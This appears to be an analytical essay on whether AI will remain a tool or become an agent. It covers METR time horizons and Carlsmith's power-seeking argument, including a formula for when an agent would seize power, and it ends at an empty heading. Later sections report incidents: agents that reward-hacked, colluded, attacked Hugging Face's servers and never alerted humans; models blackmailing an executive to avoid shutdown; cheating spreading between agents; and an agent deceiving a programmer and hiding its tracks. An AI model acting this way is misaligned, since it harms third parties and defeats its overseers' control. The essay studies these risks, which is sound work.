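Language models gave people their first good opportunity to check whether the tool camp or the agent camp had been right. In April 2023, participants in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* disagreed almost completely. JP Addison thought both camps had been fairly wrong and was tempted to call it a draw, because the models were far more general than the tool camp had expected but also "extremely non-agentic". Addison would have expected a system to need agency to become that capable, and noted that testers had to coax GPT-4 into doing things it should have done with even rudimentary agency.

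Oliver Habryka disputed the description, since the models predict people, and people are agents. He mentioned Sydney, a chatbot that had tried to persuade users not to shut it down. Daniel Kokotajlo thought AI was clearly heading towards the kind of agent that Yudkowsky's institute had warned about, and that people would have to coordinate to avoid building one. He said he would count himself very wrong if the most advanced systems five years later were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without people or to keep learning during use, unless this was because people had coordinated to slow things down.

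In the comments on *AGI isn't just a technology*, one reader said the case for agents had been almost convincing until language models showed "a very surprising lack of agency", which alignment theorists had apparently never predicted. Gwern replied that the models already showed an enormous amount of agency. They produce plans that nobody asked for, and people had found them useful for controlling robots without extra training. In June 2020, within weeks of OpenAI opening access to its model, somebody had connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself.

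The reader and Gwern were partly talking about different things. The reader meant that a model doesn't try to change the world until somebody asks it to. Gwern meant that people can easily get it to act, and that they keep doing so because it pays. Both were true in 2023. The reader had a good argument against the idea that intelligence brings its own drives, but a weak one against the economic forecast of what people would do with the models next. AutoGPT, an early attempt at a language-model agent, failed on its first quick public try, but Herd said at the time that this was no reason to expect such agents to fail for long.

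### The position in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task AI agents can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Most of the tasks used to estimate it have been software tasks.

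In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits forecasts she made in January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. Her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March a newer model had reached roughly 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was already much too conservative.

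Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or increases tenfold each year. A working week is about the top of Cotra's range, but the two figures aren't on quite the same scale because METR has since added longer tasks.

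These numbers are less exact than they look. Cotra notes that the 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This matters for anyone extending a straight line on METR's chart, because equal distances along it needn't be equally difficult.

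Time horizons measure what agents can do, but whether people will let them do it also depends on how bad a failure would be. An agent can be expected to fail about half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, but a client who can recognise a bad result can reject it and try again.

Newsroom America reports that models did poorly on the tasks in METR's update that require judgement. In one task they designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another they scored philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. Companies have little reason to keep a person involved in work they can check automatically, but they still need people for work that depends on judgement. This is a reason to expect agents to take over software well before they take over the choice of what to research or whom to hire. The need for human judgement may not last, since the models'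 judgement could improve too.

Companies already sell agents, and the length of the tasks those agents do is growing fast, which strongly favors the economic forecast. Kokotajlo's five-year period ends in April 2028, and agents already take long series of actions without people. Karnofsky's old scenario, in which a reporting program would come first and nobody would use it to build anything else, is no longer plausible.

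### What could still keep people in charge of the actions

Gwern allows that regulation or the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. The essay's example is American military drones. The Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee them. Officials had insisted that the military would never use fully autonomous drones, but by 2019 Pentagon papers discussed weapons whose actions people could only audit afterwards.

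Liability directly affects a company's incentive to keep a human reviewer. Suppose a reviewer costs a company $300 a day and prevents one bad order a month that would cost $20,000. With twenty working days in a month, the reviewer prevents an average of $1,000 a day in losses, so the company keeps the reviewer. If the loss falls on customers who can't sue, the company saves $300 a day by dropping the review. A law that makes the company pay for the damage restores its reason to keep the reviewer. But the law doesn't ensure that the review is any good, since a tired employee who approves everything may satisfy the insurer, and it doesn't turn the system under review into a tool.

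Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, has proposed a narrower rule. It would bar only systems that are autonomous, general and superhuman all at once. AlphaGo would be allowed because it is superhuman only at Go. So would a brilliant oracle that only answers questions, or an office agent no better than an ordinary clerk. Governments would give up far less under this rule than under a ban on agents, so they might find it easier to accept.

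Keeping AI a tool is difficult because autonomy is so easy to add. Tallinn noted in 2011 that a trivial program could repeatedly query an oracle for the next action and carry it out. One participant in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* observed that if the lab that develops a model doesn't connect it to the world, people on the internet quickly will. A rule like Aguirre's would therefore have to control what the developer of a general superhuman model sells, who can run the model, and what software they may attach to it. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as superhuman for systems that can finish a week of programming but can't design a useful test.

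People who expect agents tend to doubt that such rules will hold. Ngo thought nobody should rely on global coordination, because it is hard and people are generally bad at it. Herd could see one plausible future in which tools never become agents, where somebody uses powerful tool AI to make building agents impossible. These are political opinions from people who mostly study AI, so they deserve less weight than those people's views on the technology. Rules might well hold in particular fields. For example, a hospital that requires a doctor's signature on every prescription can keep that rule for decades, however software changes.

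### Putting a number on it

Nobody can assign a probability to AI staying a tool without specifying which systems, where and by when. Tallinn and Karnofsky ran into this problem in 2011, when they discussed a prediction that combined three separate claims about the first AGI. A single percentage for all three was bound to be hard to score.

A better question is whether, at the end of 2030, any major developer will be selling a general system that does multi-day tasks without a person approving each step. The answer will be no only if developers withdraw products and give up revenue. That seems about 5% likely, and almost only as a result of law or a disaster that leads to law. Whether doctors will still approve most prescriptions in 2030 is a separate question, and the answer may well be more likely yes than no.

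Neither question quite covers what a funder of alignment research needs to know, because the agents that worry Carlsmith also have strategic awareness and use it. A funder could estimate the chance that developers can build such systems by some date, then the chance that people would give them broad freedom if they could, then the chance that no law would prevent it. With illustrative values of 90%, 80% and 80%, the result is about 58%, much lower than any single estimate. The result can also be too low, because the calculation leaves out other routes, such as agency that arises by accident in a system its makers consider a tool.

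Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that systems with three properties (advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness) would be possible and affordable to build by 2070. He treats whether anyone would want such systems as a separate premise, so the 65% is not the chance that AI will become an agent.

Readers can also easily count one argument several times. Carlsmith cites Gwern's essay on the usefulness of agents, and Herd relies on the same essay. Their agreement with Gwern adds some evidence, but less than independent arguments would. Sales of coding agents are better evidence because customers don't base their purchases on the essay.

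Forecasts should also be reported with their conditions. Kokotajlo excluded the case in which people coordinate to slow AI development, so a treaty in 2027 wouldn't refute him. A funder who hopes to bring about such a treaty needs two estimates, one of what happens if nobody changes course and one of what happens if the effort is made. If funders use only the first, they are assuming that the work will fail.

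## Testing the argument that agents are the most dangerous kind

Companies will probably build capable agents, but they will also build many other products. Agents need their own research field only if they can fail in a way that other products can't. The usual claim is that a faulty agent resists attempts to repair it. This follows from fairly modest assumptions about planning, but the argument that it leads to catastrophe needs several more steps, some of which are much weaker.

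### Why a faulty agent would resist correction

Suppose a delivery company gives an agent the objective of maximising the number of parcels that its records show as delivered. The managers wanted the parcels to arrive, but the agent discovers that it can change the records without sending anything. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The agent chooses actions by predicting their results, and its model of the world includes the company's staff and computers.
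2. Some things help with almost any objective. More computing power, wider access and continued operation would all let the agent change more records.
3. Staff who notice the empty vans will want to change the objective or switch the agent off. Either would lower the count.
4. Plans that stop the staff from noticing or intervening therefore score better than plans that don't, so the agent will tend to choose them if it can.

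An agent may seek to survive as a means to its objective, even if nobody gave it that goal and it dislikes no one. Carlsmith takes a longer list of such instrumental goals from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, including better technology and keeping one's present objective. As an example of a simple system discovering an instrumental goal, he cites an OpenAI experiment that trained two teams of simulated players at hide and seek. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, but they learned to lock away ramps they didn't need, because the seekers could use them to get past the hiders' walls. Nobody was trying to discourage this behavior, and it is unclear how much planning the players did.

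The fourth step makes the harm unusual. A misaligned agent might try to spread and to evade the people containing it, and it might be better at planning than they are. Nuclear contamination can also spread and is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or evade anyone. Carlsmith allows that engineered viruses are a closer comparison, since they become harder to contain as they spread. Engineers made planes safe partly by learning from crashes, and that method works badly when a single error can grow beyond anyone's control.

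Not every misaligned agent tries to keep control. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends power to only one of two towns. People could be badly hurt, but if the agent doesn't try to keep control of the grid, engineers can take it back. This gives us reason to expect that people can stop such a passive failure once they notice it, though it may already have done very great harm by then.

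### What self-awareness adds

An agent can have a wrong objective and no information that anyone might correct it. AlphaGo has information only about the board, so it can't plan around somebody unplugging the computer. If the parcel agent has the information that it is a program its managers can stop, a shutdown becomes one more event that would lower the count, like a strike at the depot.

Self-awareness also makes tests less informative. Suppose a tester thinks an agent is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. Aligned agents always pass the test, and misaligned agents that don't recognise the test pass 20% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that the agent is aligned from 50% to 83%. If misaligned agents recognise the test and pass 95% of the time, a pass raises it only to 51%. An agent with long-term objectives could also keep behaving well after release until it had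 a better chance of achieving them.

Some of this can happen without self-awareness. Carlsmith retells an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms reproduced. Ofria measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing during the test. Some tasks sped up their reproduction, and when he randomised the test conditions, the organisms evolved to do those tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. This took repeated mutation and deletion, but an agent that understood its situation might work out the same trick before its first test.

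### What self-improvement adds

Self-improvement leaves people less time to correct mistakes. Suppose a single number could measure capability, and a lab needs six months to find and fix a certain kind of failure. By the time the fix is ready, the newest systems will be about 1.4 times as capable as the ones the lab studied if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) warn that capability could jump ahead of people's ability to understand or control the systems. Carlsmith adds that rapid progress would turn a short lead over competitors into a large advantage.

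Objectives may also change between versions, because each new version goes through training again. If each generation had a 98% chance of keeping the intended objective, and the errors were independent, the objective would have an 82% chance of surviving ten generations and a 36% chance of surviving fifty. People could catch some of these errors by checking every version, but rapid automated research would leave little time for checks. A misaligned agent would face the same problem, so if it wanted to keep its own objective, it might hesitate to build a successor whose objective it couldn't be sure of.

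Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on rapid self-improvement, because an agent that never changes can still resist correction. He puts less emphasis on runaway improvement than some earlier writers did. Self-improvement isn't specific to agents, since the AI services Drexler describes could speed up AI research too. Rapid self-improvement is therefore a reason to do all kinds of alignment research sooner, but only a weak reason to prefer research on agents.

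### Six premises and their probabilities

Carlsmith broke his argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the previous ones are true. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, to estimate the same probabilities. Carlsmith compares their figures from May 2023 with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

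| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Original report, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | 2021 total if this figure doubles (to at most 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: developers can affordably build highly capable agents with strategic awareness | 65% | 80% | 7.9% |
| Incentives: they have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 90% | 6.4% |
| Difficulty: it is much harder to build such agents without unintended power-seeking than to build ones that seek power but still look attractive to release | 40% | 58% | 10.3% |
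| Damage: some released agents seek power in ways that together cost over $1 trillion | 65% | 25% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 10.3% |
| Catastrophe: the loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% | 5.4% |

Multiplying the 2021 figures gives the original estimate:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

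Halving any one of them halves the total to 2.6%. Doubling one has less effect if it was already high, because no probability can exceed 100%.

Whether dangerous agents will exist depends on whether they are feasible to build and whether people have incentives to build them. How hard they are to align and how much damage they could do also depend on agency, because both depend on what the agents pursue and how they pursue it. Whether people lose power to them depends at least as much on how well governments and companies respond. Whether that loss of power would be a catastrophe is largely a moral judgement.

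Carlsmith published these figures in April 2021, before companies were selling coding agents, and in May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. Progress since then is mostly evidence about feasibility and incentives. If both were certain and his other figures stayed the same, the total would be 9.9%, so better forecasts of whether agents are coming could at most roughly double his original estimate. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether developers can align agents and whether people can contain the failures.

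Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree sharply about containment. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives a surprisingly similar chance of trillion-dollar damage (about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina), 13.5% on his figures and 10.4% on theirs. But he thought such damage had a 40% chance of growing into permanent disempowerment, and they thought 5%. Replacing his 40% with their 5% cuts his overall estimate from 5.1% to 0.6%.

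The superforecasters' written reviews changed Carlsmith's view little, though he became somewhat more sceptical of it. He doubts that a good record on short-term questions is strong evidence of accuracy on questions this distant. That is reasonable, but he has no such record either, and he notes that the people he discusses AI risk with most are heavily selected for being worried about it. Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the premises produced overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%, so a funder shouldn't treat the difference between 5% and 10% as meaningful.

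The total also can't show that agents are the most dangerous kind of AI, because it covers only catastrophes caused by misaligned agents seeking power. It leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. Comparing the two risks would require a separate estimate for the second.

### Whether agents would seek that much power

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong conceptual arguments for power-seeking but no public example of a misaligned AI system doing it. One of the six AI researchers interviewed for the review gave about 60% of the weight to conceptual arguments and 40% to examples, but admitted that these numbers were guesses. None of the six was a sceptic. At that time, the case for the danger depended largely on whether the reasoning was sound.

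Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if power is useful for most objectives, it doesn't follow that most agents will pursue it, let alone until they have permanently disempowered humanity. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad cares about other things too. Similarly, an agent that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned but may still care far more about people than about tea.

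Carlsmith had addressed the comparison with people in 2021, writing that few people try to found a billion-dollar company but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People may therefore hold back from seeking power because it is hard to get. This only partly answers Thorstad, since picking up a cheque hurts nobody and people also hold back because they care about others. Carlsmith and Thorstad disagree about whether developers can reliably train an agent to care in this way.

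Thorstad is fairly optimistic that developers can avoid giving agents badly wrong objectives. Many of the standard examples of wrong objectives come from very simple systems, such as a program that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. Thorstad asked a language model, GPT-4o, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. But Carlsmith distinguishes understanding what people want from pursuing it, and a model can give the right answer in a chat whether or not it would act on it. Thorstad shows that nobody has proved that agents will seek catastrophic amounts of power. A 5% estimate of that risk doesn't require such a proof, but it does require some reason to think that developers could fail this badly.

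Thorstad also examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They proved, roughly, that most ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among the situations it could reach favour keeping more options open. Suppose an agent could end up in one of five situations, including being switched off. If each is equally likely to have the highest reward, being switched off is best only a fifth of the time.

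Thorstad replaces the off switch with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can't leave once it enters. With twenty of these states and four other situations, the same reasoning implies that the agent will prefer Dreamland five times out of six. A defender could answer that a clever agent would see the twenty states as nearly the same, but then we can't learn much about the off switch by counting states either. Training also doesn't assign objectives at random. The objection to the theorem seems right, but the parcel example doesn't depend on the theorem, because it starts from an agent that already has a particular wrong objective.

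In an essay of February 2025, Carlsmith says that his earlier work left this part of the argument too vague. An agent may have some reason to seek power and still have better reasons not to. He therefore compares its best option for seizing power with its best permitted option. Written as a formula, the comparison is roughly that the agent will try to seize power if:

p × S + (1 − p) × F − I > N

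Here p is the chance of success, S is the value of success to the agent, F is the value of failure, I is how much the agent objects to the necessary means, such as lying or hacking, and N is the value of its best permitted option. With S at 100, F at −50, I at 20 and N at 40, the agent needs a chance of success above 73%. Good security lowers p, training against dishonesty raises I, and giving the agent attractive permitted options raises N.

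An extremely capable agent would escape most of these restraints. If it could take over easily and in many different ways, p would be close to 1, and it could probably find a route it didn't object to, so the value of I would be close to 0. Trying to take over would then be worthwhile if it valued success even slightly more than its best permitted option. Carlsmith thinks that the older arguments tended to assume an agent this powerful, and that the conclusion is much less clear for weaker agents. Rapid self-improvement could produce such a powerful agent before anyone had prepared for it. Slightly weaker AI systems might help guard against it, but people would then depend on those systems not to cooperate with it.

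### Short deadlines and limited tasks

Seizing and using power both take time. If an agent cares only about finishing a piece of code in the next ten minutes, breaking into another company's computers probably isn't worth the trouble. Carlsmith thinks many useful tasks are short enough that an agent would have little reason to seek power on a large scale, and he sees no strong commercial case for agents that care about the future without any time limit.

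Some customers will still want an agent to manage a pension or help a company grow over five years. Training on tasks with many steps could also produce longer-term objectives than the developers intended. A period short enough to be safe now may not stay safe, because a faster agent can do more in ten minutes. We can't infer how long-term an agent's objectives are from METR's time horizons, because an agent may finish a week of human work in much less time.

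Giving an agent a task with a natural end point helps too. A well-known objection is Bostrom's example of an AI whose only task is to make one paperclip, and which takes over the world to be extra sure that it has succeeded. Suppose the agent is already 99% sure, a successful takeover would make it 99.9% sure, and a failed takeover would mean no paperclip. If p is the chance that the takeover works, the agent gains from trying only if p × 0.999 is greater than 0.99, so p must be above 99.1%. A limited task therefore removes the incentive to take over for almost any agent that could fail, but not for one that is practically certain to succeed.

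### Consistent behaviour and real goals

Some arguments that agents are dangerous assume that a capable system will behave consistently, as though it were maximising a score. This assumption is much weaker than it sounds, because any behaviour can be described as maximising some score. Even a broken thermostat fits that description, and it has no use for money or computing power.

Carlsmith avoids the problem by starting from agentic planning. This makes his argument sounder, but it applies only to systems that actually plan. His 2025 essay adds that a dangerous agent must also stick to its plans, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and soon stops.

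An agent must also consider seizing power before it can choose to do so. Most people rarely think about murder as a way to get what they want, and training might similarly teach an agent to ignore plans for gaining power. Carlsmith doubted this in 2021 because the agent would have to keep overlooking an option that it understood and that would help it. This doubt is strongest for agents built to find solutions that people have missed.

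### Whether multiplying understates the risk

Multiplying six probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. If six premises each get 90%, the probability that all are true is only 53%, and people may be reluctant to go above 90% even when they should. They may also forget to estimate each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. For example, if agents have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, people have failed to control them, so further failure is more likely in that case than it seems today.

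The superforecasters' answers fit this worry. Their figures for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. Some of the gap may arise because these are group medians, and a product of medians need not equal the median of the products. Carlsmith tried a version of his argument with only three premises and again got about 5%, but he had made his answers consistent with the first version, so this is a weak check. Even if all his figures are right, his total is a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the same premises in the Alignment Newsletter and got 3%, which he then thought should be nearer 4%.

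*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects that the report estimates how likely people are to avoid a catastrophe, when it could estimate how likely they are to reach a state in which one is extremely improbable. The second approach can make the risk look far higher. Suppose safety requires that researchers find a method that works, that every leading developer uses it, and that it keeps working as systems improve. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of safety is 51%, which seems to leave a 49% risk. But this calculation is biased the other way, toward overstating the risk, since people might avoid a catastrophe without meeting all three conditions. A funder would do better to make both calculations, estimate the risk directly as well, and look for the assumption that makes the answers differ.

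## Weighing the evidence from incidents and experiments with agents

In 2023, Hadshar found no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power. As of late 2026, there is plenty of evidence to examine, including an attack in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers. Four questions help in deciding how much weight to give any such finding.

1. Did the system act for an end that nobody gave it? An agent that cheats to finish its task is a different problem from one that has abandoned the task for something else.
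2. Did knowledge of its own situation matter? If an agent would have behaved the same way without knowing that it was an AI under test, its behaviour is no evidence about self-awareness.
3. How artificial was the setting? A scenario that leaves a model only bad options can show that it is capable of a bad act, but not how often it would choose one at work.
4. Would a tool have done the same harm? If so, the finding is a reason to study AI safety, but not to favour research on agents.

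### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, using only that flaw. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test, and it intended to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

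Many of the tasks were probably impossible, because the flaw gave no way to reach the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on a shared internal service, and other agents found it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

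In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reconstruct what followed. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold commercially. OpenAI says the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

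According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the agents had already found a general method for producing the flags within four hours. Some had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked.

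The evidence for that motive is the agents' "chain of thought", the text a model writes to itself before it acts. (In this section, saying that an agent believed or wanted something means that it wrote so in its chain of thought.) METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 mentioned wider access or credentials, and only 21 mentioned helping the other agents. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 of them and finding solutions or records for about 30.

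Helping the others still mattered a great deal to how the group worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could only benefit agents still running. One agent had a very large budget left when others urged it to end its run for the group's sake. It agreed, writing that its own prospects were probably close to nothing anyway.

### Who declined, and who told a human

Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but these concerns rarely stopped them. One summed up its position as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

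METR describes one agent that declined to take part at all. It worked out that another agent was probably behind some malicious uploads, and wrote that it should stay away from them. OpenAI found several more that "walked away". Other agents, in the middle of a large break-in, set odd limits on what they would do. One considered using a stolen email account to send a researcher a polite request for access to a dataset, and asked the group for its consent. Another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

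A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none tried. Some wrote that it wasn't their task, and others wrote that they saw no way to do it, though they didn't look for one.

These refusals matter for Thorstad's argument that a misaligned agent may still care about other things. The agents had some scruples, which occasionally changed what they did but gave way easily. For example, OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

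### Putting the four questions to the incident

Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, but most of their reasons for doing so were about passing the test. That looks like reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the task's purpose. Helping the group is harder to trace to anything OpenAI asked for. OpenAI says it trains some agents to cooperate on shared tasks, and that the habit spread to agents that should have worked alone. It also found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced it.

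The agents reasoned at length about who would score them and how, and without their beliefs about this they would have had little reason to attack anyone. Their main belief was false, so self-awareness can evidently make an agent more dangerous even when it is wrong about its situation.

The setting was much less artificial than a laboratory scenario, since nobody staged the attack and the servers belonged to a real company. It was still unusual because the agents had hacking tasks, often impossible ones, and some had budgets large enough to run for days. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The number of remaining incidents would still depend on how many agents a company runs. If one agent in ten misbehaved in the test, a 100-fold reduction would lower that to one in a thousand,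 and a company running a million agents would still have a thousand incidents.

A tool would not have caused this harm. A program that answers questions could have helped a human attacker, but no human wanted an attack. The incident therefore counts in favour of research on agents, especially groups of them.

### What the investigators could and couldn't establish

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The model made mistakes that they noticed only later, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case its write-up did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose.

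The records had problems too. About 7% of the transcripts contained results that agents had faked while testing ways to fool the scorer, although all the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious. The investigators couldn't run the research model themselves, and their agreement didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse, or anything that happened after 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters by 19 July.

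The counts of agents and messages are therefore much more reliable than the account of motives. The finding that the agents seldom tried to deceive people is the least secure, because it relies on a model to notice deception by copies of itself and by a similar model. Other incidents suggest that agents sometimes try to. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent invented several identities to persuade a real programmer to accept malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

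### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment in which Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers control of the email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

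This may be weaker evidence of an instrumental goal than it seems, even though no instruction told the models to protect themselves. The researchers deliberately left few other ways to prevent the shutdown and placed emails revealing the affair where the model would find them. Those emails resemble clues in a detective story, and a model that has learned from such stories may continue the plot.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. It may behave better when it thinks it is being tested, or the runs in which it noticed the test may have differed in some other way, since the researchers didn't assign the belief at random.

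Anthropic later reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer resort to blackmail in this test. This is a real improvement in a specific behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about the models' general tendencies, because the scenario was famous by then and newer models are better at recognising tests. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest. It showed that models could blackmail someone without being instructed to, when there were few real incidents to study.

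### Cheating that spreads between agents

Researchers can test the reason the agent gave for continuing, which was that its peers were "doing it". *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models. Preregistered means that Vaid fixed the design and analysis before seeing any results.

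The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. For example, a test of an addition program might expect 2 + 2 to be 5. An honest agent would submit correct code that fails the test or report that the test is wrong, while a cheating agent would add a special rule that returns 5 for that sum. The instructions always forbade such cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task.

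In most of the experiments, agents could also read a record of what their teammates had submitted. The table gives results for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which Vaid used in 14 of the 17 experiments.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
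| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| A new problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on the previous one | 70% |
| A new problem, after an empty record on the previous one | 32% |

Vaid offers two explanations for the jump from 4% to 94%. The word "accepted" may work as permission, or the teammate's code may show the agent how to pass. There is evidence for both. A statement that passing code is accepted led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 that saw an empty record without the statement, and neither group had any code to copy. But many agents copied cheats that the record marked as rejected, which permission can't explain.

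The permission explanation makes the result somewhat less alarming. An agent that reads a rule, and then sees the system accept work that breaks it, might reasonably conclude that nobody means the rule seriously. That is still a problem for whoever wrote the rule, but the agent's behavior is closer to misjudging what people want than to pursuing something they don't want.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting a warning, but only if they did so early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the earlier cheat had been accepted, but 82% did when it showed that the cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem, so cheating doesn't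 always persist.

The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Anthropic's training in general may not deserve the credit, because Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Still, the result shows that a capable model needn't cheat.

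The setting was artificial, with one kind of task and, in most experiments, a cheat that Vaid had planted. The agents needed to know how the system would judge their code, but little else about themselves. On the fourth question, Vaid also tested two small open models that couldn't run anything and gave only one reply, and they too cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. A program that suggests code for a person to use might therefore pick up the same bad habit from its surroundings. The spread of the habit does need agents, because they read and build on each other's work without a person in between.

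### AI that speeds up AI research

None of this is evidence about self-improvement. The Hugging Face attackers shared tools and discoveries, but they didn't train a better model. The best evidence of it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR had access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

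This is a company using AI to build better AI. METR measured how fast the company's research was moving, and people there still decide what to train. An agent improving itself in the stronger sense would choose changes to itself or its successor to pursue its own objective, and faster research isn't evidence of that.

Even if no agent has any such objective, the faster pace leaves labs about half as much time to fix a failure before their models advance. But the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and progress may be slower where success is hard to define. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

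### Whether training is the cause

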